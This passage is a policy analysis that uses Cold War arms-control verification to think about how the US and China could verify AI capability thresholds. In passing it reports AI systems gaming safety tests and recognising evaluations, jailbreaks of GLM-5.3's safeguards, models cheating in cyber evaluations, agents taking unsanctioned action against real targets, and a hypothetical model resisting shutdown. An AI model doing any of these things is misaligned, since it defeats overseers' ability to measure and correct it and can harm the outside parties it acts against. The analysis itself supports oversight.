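Some of the shared vocabulary also came from the Soviet side. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the US delegation, testified to senators in July 1972 that the talks had been less a dialogue than "a U.S. monologue". But in the same testimony, published in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973), he complained that the United States had adopted Soviet language on "forward based systems", meaning American nuclear weapons stationed within reach of the Soviet Union. The term carried with it the Soviet view that these weapons belonged in the talks. Van Cleave thought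 the Americans had been too eager for a deal, so he had reason to stress such concessions, but the United States did adopt the term.

Rivals do not always accept such figures. In the talks on conventional forces in Europe, which ran alongside SALT, the two sides could not agree on how many troops the Soviet bloc had. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reports that this dispute stalled the talks for most of their 15 years, until the bloc published its own data in 1989. Soldiers are much harder to count by satellite than missile silos, so Moscow could deny Western estimates of its troops more easily than estimates of its missiles.

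### The SALT II data base

SALT II needed totals because it set ceilings. The treaty text (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) limits each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers at first and 2,250 from January 1981. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The same day, the two delegations signed a list of agreed numbers for 1 November 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces.

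| Agreed numbers, 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

By these numbers, Moscow would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers to reach 2,250, and Washington 34. The numbers also allow a rough check on the American count of 1,618 Soviet ICBM silos in 1972. The Soviet Union had since added 210 submarine launchers. If it had retired one silo for each, 1,408 would have remained. The agreed list has 1,398, so the American count was evidently close.

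On the day of signing, each government also made a separate declaration about its own forces. The Soviet declaration listed 608 launchers for ICBMs with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), up from 576 in the agreed list less than eight months earlier. The two sides planned to update the numbers at every session of a joint commission.

The Soviet Union declared its full strategic forces nearly ten years after the SALT talks opened in Helsinki. Even then, the Federation of American Scientists explains, the United States did not rely on the data for verification. The shared list was meant to ensure that both sides applied the treaty in the same way. In a February 1978 report printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Paul Warnke, the chief US negotiator, stressed that American confidence rested on monitoring, not trust. He conceded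 that some cheating might go undetected, but thought the United States would discover any significant cheating in time to respond.

Satellites could not detect some capabilities, most importantly the number of warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators adopted a counting rule. Once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it actually carried. An equivalent rule for AI would rate every copy of a model at the highest level of dangerous capability that any tester had elicited from it, regardless of the filters on a particular service.

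At a closed hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn pointed out a gap in such rules. The Soviet Union could test a missile with four or five warheads even though the missile had room for 50 or 75. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, replied that using an untested system would be a terribly big risk. His answer works well for nuclear war, in which a country gets one chance, but poorly for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can look for a hidden ability in private and try as often as they like.

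SALT also shows the risk of loose drafting. An American participant at the 1994 reunion recalled an earlier agreement in which a 5% allowance on the dimensions of missile silos turned out to mean 15% in volume (1.05³ ≈ 1.16). The agreement therefore permitted larger silos than some Americans had thought.

Moscow used American numbers but remained free to reject American proposals. In March 1977 the new Carter administration proposed much deeper cuts than the two sides had been discussing, and the Soviet leadership rejected them. Dobrynin said Washington had prepared the agenda alone and brought it to Moscow, and asked, "Why did we have to accept it?" Two American officials, Leslie Gelb and William Hyland, worked out a three-part compromise: a treaty lasting until 1985, a protocol covering the unsettled issues only until the end of 1981, and a statement of principles to guide later talks.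 A similarly short protocol might suit AI thresholds, since neither government could be sure that today's wording would still make sense in three years.

The Senate never approved SALT II. Both governments promised to observe it anyway, but President Reagan ended the American promise in May 1986 after accusing Moscow of violations. Secrecy also persisted, and veteran American negotiators thought in 1985 that the US delegation still tended to know more about both sides' arsenals than the Soviet delegation did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation*.

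The analogy to AI fails mainly because the parties know less about the systems in question. A Soviet general could check an American estimate against the Soviet Union's own records, but a Chinese official has no such records for Anthropic's Mythos and cannot measure its capabilities by satellite. Anthropic itself could say only that it was unable to rule out a dangerous level of capability in Claude Opus 4.

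### The test ban and the rock under Kazakhstan

Checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, took more than counting. The treaty prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, from 31 March 1976. The two governments had agreed on the limit, but the measurement was one-sided. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres, and they had learned to interpret such waves largely from explosions in Nevada, where they knew the yields.

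The estimate rests on the formula

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

in which m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant b gives the rate at which magnitude rises with yield. The constant a depends on the test site, especially on how well the rock there and the mantle beneath it transmit the waves. Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b).

Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, hard rock that transmits it well. An explosion there therefore produces a higher magnitude than an equally large one in Nevada. Suppose the difference is 0.4 in magnitude and b is 0.75. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of

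10^(0.4 ÷ 0.75) = 10^0.533 ≈ 3.4.

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, which the treaty allowed, would look like one of about 512 kilotons without a correction. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how much to subtract. If the true difference was 0.4 magnitude units and an analyst subtracted only 0.2, the same test would still appear to be about 277 kilotons.

The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past explosions at each geologically distinct test area, along with data on the rock. With a few known yields, analysts could have calibrated their yield estimates for the Soviet site. But the two governments were to exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States did not ratify it for sixteen years. Doubts about verification became a reason not to ratify, which in turn held back the data that would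 have improved verification.

The dispute became political in the 1980s. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Moscow denied it, and many American seismologists thought the accusation relied on yield estimates that the government had not corrected enough. The Central Intelligence Agency lowered its estimates in 1986 after revising its method. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the seismic record was consistent with Soviet compliance.

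The administration preferred to measure explosions on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a long electrical cable into a hole near the nuclear device, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up as it spreads through the rock. Instruments at the surface send pulses down the cable to track how quickly it shortens. A faster shock means a larger yield. Because the cable is so close to the device, the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismograph does not affect the estimate, although analysts still need to know the properties of the rock around the hole.

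In 1986, Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to watch the method being used. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had suspended Soviet tests and wanted a complete ban, declined. But that summer the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists from a private project set up instruments near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union later resumed its tests. Official talks on testing began in November 1987, and the two governments agreed to try out their methods together.

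In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries took measurements close to each explosion, and seismographs recorded it from a distance, so both sides could compare the seismic magnitude with an independently measured yield. The Soviet Union accepted an American method on its own soil, but Soviet scientists got the same access in Nevada and brought their own instruments.

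President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990 that turned the experiment into a standing right. If one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure the yield at the site and record the explosion at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it and two months after the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test.

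A similar dispute could arise in AI, where two testers who use different settings can place the same model on opposite sides of a line. Like the seismologists, they would be arguing about calibration without realising it.

The same remedy works less well for AI. The rock at a test site stays the same, so a few explosions of known yield can correct every later estimate there. Test settings affect AI models less predictably. Turning on reasoning raised one model's Shanghai score for hazardous knowledge and lowered another's. Testers also have no dangerous ability of known size to calibrate against. However, joint AI testing is easier to repeat than the 1988 experiment, because testers can run a model as often as they like, while an explosion happens only once.

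### The missile regime and China

China has more direct experience of being asked to follow other countries' technical limits. On 16 April 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common export rules that is a political arrangement rather than a treaty. Under its strictest rules, members are to refuse nearly all requests to export rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The seven governments took 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and a range of 300 kilometres was enough to matter between neighbouring rivals.

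China had no part in writing these rules and was selling missiles abroad at the time. Chinese officials objected that a small group of countries had imposed its standards on others. They also pointed out that the rules did not cover combat aircraft, which can deliver the same weapons and which the United States sold in large numbers. The point about aircraft was a fair criticism of where the line lay, and it resembles the worry that an American AI threshold would restrict what Chinese developers release without restricting American products.

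Chinese policy changed in steps over the next fifteen years, usually close to an American sanction or concession.

| Period | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | Sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, then a waiver in March 1992 | Written pledge in February 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines |
| 1993–1994 | New sanctions in August 1993, then an agreement to lift them | Promise in October 1994 not to export ground-to-ground missiles that reach the 300 km and 500 kg limit |
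| November 2000 | Waiver of sanctions over past exports, and an offer to resume licensing satellite launches in China | Promise not to help other countries build missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls |
| 2001–2002 | Sanctions on another Chinese company in September 2001 | Export regulations and a control list in August 2002 |
| 2004 | No agreement among the regime's members to admit China | Application for membership |

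The sanctions hurt mainly because they affected more than missiles. China earned money and prestige by launching commercial satellites, and it needed American export licences for the many that contained American parts. Washington could therefore offer licences in return for a promise. But sanctions also provoked resistance. After the United States imposed sanctions in August 1993, a Chinese vice foreign minister warned that China might have to reconsider its commitment to the regime. Beijing had been similarly angry in 1992, when the United States agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The timing suggests that inducements and pressure worked together, though it does not prove that either caused a particular step. The regulations of August 2002, for instance, also came two months before President Jiang Zemin visited President George W. Bush in Texas, when both governments wanted good news.

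Even with exact numbers, the two sides disagreed about what the limit meant. China said the M-11 missile had a range of less than 300 kilometres with a warhead of about 800 kilograms, which would have put it within the limit. American officials replied that the missile would fly farther with a lighter warhead, and could carry a 500-kilogram warhead more than 300 kilometres. In the joint statement of October 1994, China accepted that a missile should be judged by its "inherent capability" and not by the load its maker advertises. The M-11 argument resembles the question of whether to test an AI model with its safeguards on or off.

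In January 1993, after China had promised to follow the guidelines, the regime's members extended them to missiles intended for chemical and biological weapons. China held that its pledge covered only the original guidelines. A Chinese negotiator would likewise have good reason to specify which version of an American company's framework a pledge covers.

By 2002 China had a control list that closely resembled that of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and it required a licence to export listed items. It then asked to join the regime. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it at their October 2004 meeting in Seoul. The United States still doubted that China was enforcing its rules against Chinese companies. China has remained outside since, so it has no say in changes to the regime's wording, most of which it has adopted. Chinese officials could reasonably cite that outcome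 if Washington asked them to adopt an AI threshold first and discuss their role later.

This comparison with AI fails on enforcement. Customs officers can stop a missile shipment, but developers can publish a model's weights worldwide in an afternoon, and export licences cannot control them after that. The United States could still offer to relax its restrictions on advanced chip exports if China accepted a safety threshold. But Chinese regulators already list such restrictions among the risks to AI, and the offer would confirm the suspicion that the threshold is a tool of trade policy.

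### What the rivals accepted

The table sorts the three cases by the four uses of a determination. For missiles and explosions, "evidence" means the other side's figures or findings, and "precedent" means a rule about what must follow from them.

| Case | Evidence | Wording | Precedent | Binding verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | Yes, as working figures | Many American names and categories, with some Soviet ones | No, the two sides bargained over limits and cuts | No |
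| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Not until both sides could measure | The limit was joint, and Moscow accepted an American measuring method | The treaty itself fixed what was allowed | No, Moscow denied the alleged violations |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No, China disputed findings about its exports | Yes, the 300 km and 500 kg limit | Gradually, with national rules in 2002 | No |

The Soviet Union and China did not let the United States decide whether they had broken a rule. China made concessions on wording and on what should follow from it, but only when it got something in return. Rivals accepted evidence most readily in SALT, where the Soviet military could check it privately, and least readily when it accompanied an accusation.

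These are also favourable cases. The conventional force talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated alongside their allies, made no progress for years, and a broader sample would include more failures of that kind. Even the successes depended on shared units of measurement, which "significant uplift" lacks. Both sides could argue about how many kilotons an explosion had released or how far an M-11 would fly with a lighter load, but they agreed on what a kiloton and a kilometre were.

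In addition, governments drew all of these lines and could bargain over them. Washington opened its own test site to Soviet scientists, accepted the same 150-kiloton limit and waived sanctions on Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do any of this for their thresholds. The US government would first have to adopt a company's threshold as its own and accept it for American models, which it has not done.

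The pace of AI may be the hardest difference to overcome. Moscow took almost ten years to disclose its own missile numbers, and China took nearly five to promise in writing to follow the missile guidelines. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months.

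## How both sides could test and confirm a determination

American and Soviet scientists settled much of their argument over bomb yields by measuring the same explosions. The United States and China could try something similar with AI models. Both could test a model that each can run itself, each could test its own models and send the other the results, or a third body could do the testing. Scientists could also agree on wording before any testing. Parts of all four approaches already exist, though the two governments have coordinated hardly any of the work.

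### Testing the same open-weight model

A joint test of an open-weight model requires no access to anyone's secrets. Both sides download the same weights, agree on the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring, run the tests separately and compare results. If the results differ, they can exchange logs to look for the cause.

American and British institutes already do their half of this by testing Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published such tests since September 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directs. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded Zhipu's model, ran it on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check the set-up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's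 AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models. The two institutes also worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

| Published | Tester | Chinese models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost all benchmarks, and far easier to jailbreak |
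| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, still behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier overall |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, with fewer refusals in biology than US models |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Four to seven months behind closed models in cyber |
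| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Well behind leading US models in cyber |

CAISI estimates a model's overall ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.1). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

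Most of these findings are rankings, but the Kimi K3 test came closer to a determination. UK AISI and CAISI used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it the task and initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders.

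Chinese and American testers have already measured the same model on the same benchmark, apparently without planning to. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran DeepSeek-R1-0528 on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges it uses to set one of its yellow lines, and the model solved 25%. CAISI reported 35.5% for the same model. Since 35.5% of 40 is 14.2 challenges, CAISI probably averaged several attempts, whereas the Shanghai laboratory allowed one. Both scores are below the yellow line of 40%, so the testers would have agreed on the zone despite a gap of more than ten points. CAISI's other scores would have put GPT-5 (73.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (46.9%) over the line, and Kimi K2 Thinking exactly on it.

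### How far the results can be shared

The choice of benchmarks can affect the result more than the choice of tester. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones, put the gap at eight months. The gap was five months on UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks. These figures cover different abilities, so all three could be right.

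An unusually wide range of organizations has tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies among those who worked on it. It reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, more than double the previous model's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled from the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from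 an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but anyone with the weights can check the claim about GLM-5.3.

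Testers in China, Japan and the United States all found strong cyber ability in the model, but they would still struggle to agree on a score. Zhipu ran each ExploitBench task three times and credited the model with everything it achieved in any run, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI uses its own version of the benchmark, with different software around the model. CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2 also differ, from 21.4% in the assessment it completed on 8 July to 24% in the joint publication of 23 July, a difference well beyond the stated error of 0.9 points.

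The larger obstacle is that Chinese testers cannot test US models the way US testers can test Chinese ones. CAISI tested leading US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which Chinese testers cannot do. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes did not name the American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the unnamed US group. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the Kimi K3 measurement but not the US one.

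Politics also makes the results harder to share. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Alongside tests of hacking and jailbreaks, CAISI scored the models on how often they echoed misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. An official in Beijing who wanted to dismiss the security findings could point to that measure and call the whole evaluation political.

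It is unclear whether the Chinese government has formally responded to any of these results. Chinese commentary on related American work has been wary. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates a Washington think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, with an introduction warning readers that the contents do not represent objective facts. But Concordia AI, a Chinese tester commissioned by DeepSeek, reached the same general conclusion as CAISI, that V4 Pro was below the best models of its time. This was not a strict replication of CAISI's work, because Concordia AI tested a later version.

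Both sides could still use open-weight models to calibrate their tests of closed ones. CAISI has already tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If American and Chinese testers got similar results for gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, each would have some reason to trust the other's procedure on a closed model. Calibration is the part of the Joint Verification Experiment that carries over best to AI.

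### Models that recognise tests

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found in June 2026 that several Chinese models had become much better at recognising safety tests. The lab used fictional scenarios, developed by Anthropic, that threaten the model's goals or continued operation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1, 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The Chinese models had started near zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

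The headlines overstated the finding. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, said that recognition could make deliberate cheating possible. A model may call a scenario fictional without changing its behaviour, and it may do so after deciding what to do.

Models' ability to recognise tests is nevertheless a serious problem for comparing results. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 40% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in 10% of those it does. If an American scenario is convincing and the model recognises it only 17% of the time, testers will measure about 35% resistance. If a Chinese scenario is less convincing and the model recognises it 60% of the time, they will measure 22%. The results differ even though the model is the same and both laboratories measured it correctly. Laboratories should therefore report the recognition rate alongside each result.

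IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A model that recognizes it is being tested might hide either an ability or a bad tendency. If the model's weights are open, testers can check for a hidden ability by training the model on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. They have no equally direct way to find out how it would behave if it believed the situation was real. The first shared thresholds should therefore cover abilities, such as completing an attack, and leave tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, until later.

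In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Claude's scores suggest that Beijing could raise the same objection about American models.

### Exchanging results without the questions

The two governments could also exchange findings on models that only one of them can test. They would first agree on a threshold and a reporting form. Each would then test its own companies' models with its own questions and send the other the model's name and version, the test conditions and the finding.

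This arrangement answers much of the objection that testing spreads dangerous knowledge. A good biological test contains hazardous questions and an even more hazardous answer key, but the other side doesn't need either. In its biological test of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions and published only how often each model answered and in how much detail. It did not check whether the answers were correct. The published results showed that GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones, without giving readers hazardous information.

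Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a similar compromise from Canada's institute, which recommended that testers be open about their purpose and method but withhold hazardous data and details of successful jailbreaks.

Sharing the results would still carry some risk. If Washington told Beijing that a model had mastered one difficult stage of weapons work, Beijing would also learn that current methods can achieve this. Reporting only whether a model is above or below an agreed threshold would reveal less than a list of scores.

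The main obstacle is that the recipient has to trust a result it cannot reproduce. Calibration would help here too if each side ran every secret test on gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 and sent the scores with its finding. If the American test ranked GLM-5.2 as far more dangerous than gpt-oss and the Chinese test ranked them the opposite way, both sides would know they were measuring different things. They could also exchange a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In a later dispute, an agreed inspector could use it to confirm that the tester had not swapped in easier questions.

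Software may eventually allow a closer check. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop evaluations that protect the secrets of both the AI developer and the owner of the test data. With these, a Chinese laboratory might run questions on an American model without showing them to the company, and receive only the score. The laboratory would still need proof that the company had connected the right model and not a weaker one.

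### A third body

A body that both governments trusted could test models from both countries under the same conditions. The closest existing candidate is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's list of the network's ten members does not include China. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

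Members of the network have run joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the general knowledge of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. UK AISI announced another in July 2025, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and the network did not use them to declare that a model had reached a threshold. But they show that institutes in different countries can run a test together and compare results.

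The network has also published a guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI explains that it covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to generate answers, the scoring criteria and the effort put into elicitation. American and Chinese evaluations now differ in these respects. Chinese laboratories could follow the guide without joining the network, but they would be adopting rules from a group that had left them out, as China did with missile exports. CAISI (2026) has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which will probably make the guide harder to recommend in Beijing.

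About thirty governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, a review of published research chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report does not test models, so it cannot make determinations. It could, however, record where American and Chinese findings agree and explain why they differ elsewhere. Officials on both sides could then cite the report without citing each other.

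The United Nations offers a wider membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) counts the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance among the main changes of the past year. But a dialogue between governments has no laboratory for testing a determination. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese regulators favour, would need to convince Washington that it was independent of Beijing.

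Any third body would also need access to closed models with their safeguards off. American companies have given their own government's testers that access, but they would be far more reluctant if the staff included Chinese officials. Security is another difficulty. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A new international laboratory would have to contain the most dangerous models of two rival countries, and an accident could damage relations between them.

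A more modest version seems achievable. The third body would write the tests and keep them secret, and each government would run them on its own companies' models with observers present. Singapore would be a plausible host, since it belongs to the network and already has a laboratory that tests both Chinese and American models.

### Agreeing on the wording first

Scientists from both countries have made more progress than their governments in agreeing on wording. In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines. The table lists them in paraphrase, along with what a tester would still have to decide.

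| What no AI system should do | What a tester would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | How much human help is enough |
| Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | What counts as undue |
| Substantially increase someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How large an increase, and compared with what |
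| Carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss |
| Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

None of the five lines includes a number. The line on cyberattacks is the easiest to test because it specifies that the system acts by itself.

In Shanghai in July 2025, participants in the same series called for red lines that others could verify, covering both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do. They also thought developers should tell their governments when a model reaches an important threshold, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, but again they set no test score.

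The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested examples, including self-replication and AI control of nuclear weapons, but the signatories did not agree on which capabilities to forbid or how to measure them. The deadline is weeks away, and no public agreement between Washington and Beijing comes close to setting enforceable red lines.

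People who disagree about numbers can easily sign a text that has none, so these appeals show shared fears more than a shared standard. They are still useful for negotiations. Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing text, so a Chinese official can cite it without relying on an American company. A drafter could also add a baseline and a test to each line.

The US government has begun working on how to measure one of the missing quantities, uplift from AI. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, is taking public comments on a draft about evaluating it until 22 February 2027. Chinese scientists could comment on the draft or publish their own version. If they published one, negotiators could compare how each side measures uplift, which would be more precise than comparing lists of dangers.

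### An illustration: when to raise the alarm

An alert threshold for the planned US-China incident channel is a good first use for these methods, because reaching it would only trigger a faster warning. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. The two governments agree on the wording. A model reaches the fast-alert level if it can take over a simulated company network without human help, starting from limited access.
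2. Each government builds its own secret network, about as large and as difficult as the British one.
3. Both run GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on their networks and adjust the difficulty until the results are similar.
4. Each tests its own country's leading models 30 times, with safeguards off and the same limit on computing. A model that succeeds at least ten times goes on the fast-alert list.
5. They exchange the lists, with the version of each model and the test conditions, but no attack methods.
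6. If a model enters an outside system without permission, the government of its home country warns the other within three days. If the model is on the list, the limit is six hours.

Thirty attempts are necessary because, with only ten, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail every attempt about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). One tester could then report that the model can do the task and another that it cannot. The table shows how the rule in step 4 would treat three models, assuming attempts are independent.

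| True success rate | Chance of at least ten successes in 30 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 0.05% |
| 33% | About 57% |
| 60% | About 99.9% |

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts, and the best American models succeeded in six or seven. If those results are close to the true rates, the rule would almost always distinguish Kimi K3 from the American models, but it would be unreliable for a model whose rate falls in between. For open-weight models, which both governments can test, a positive result from either government could be enough to confirm a determination.

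The runs would cost very little. UK AISI puts a single run on its network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, so 30 runs would cost about $2,550 and $1,380 respectively. Reading the records of the runs would take more work, because UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers would have to check that a model had really taken over the network rather than exploited a fault in the test.

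Under these rules, the break-in at Hugging Face would have required a warning to Beijing within three days, or within six hours if either OpenAI model was on the list. One of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI might not have tested it in time, so an untested model should count as listed.

China would be accepting a jointly written threshold and using American results as evidence. The only precedent it would be accepting is a duty, shared with the United States, to warn sooner when a more capable model is involved. Regular exchanges of lists would also give officials practice using the channel before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking.

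The rules would not cover models that an army or intelligence service keeps secret. If one of those models escaped, its government would have to choose between admitting that it exists and letting the other side mistake an accident for an attack.
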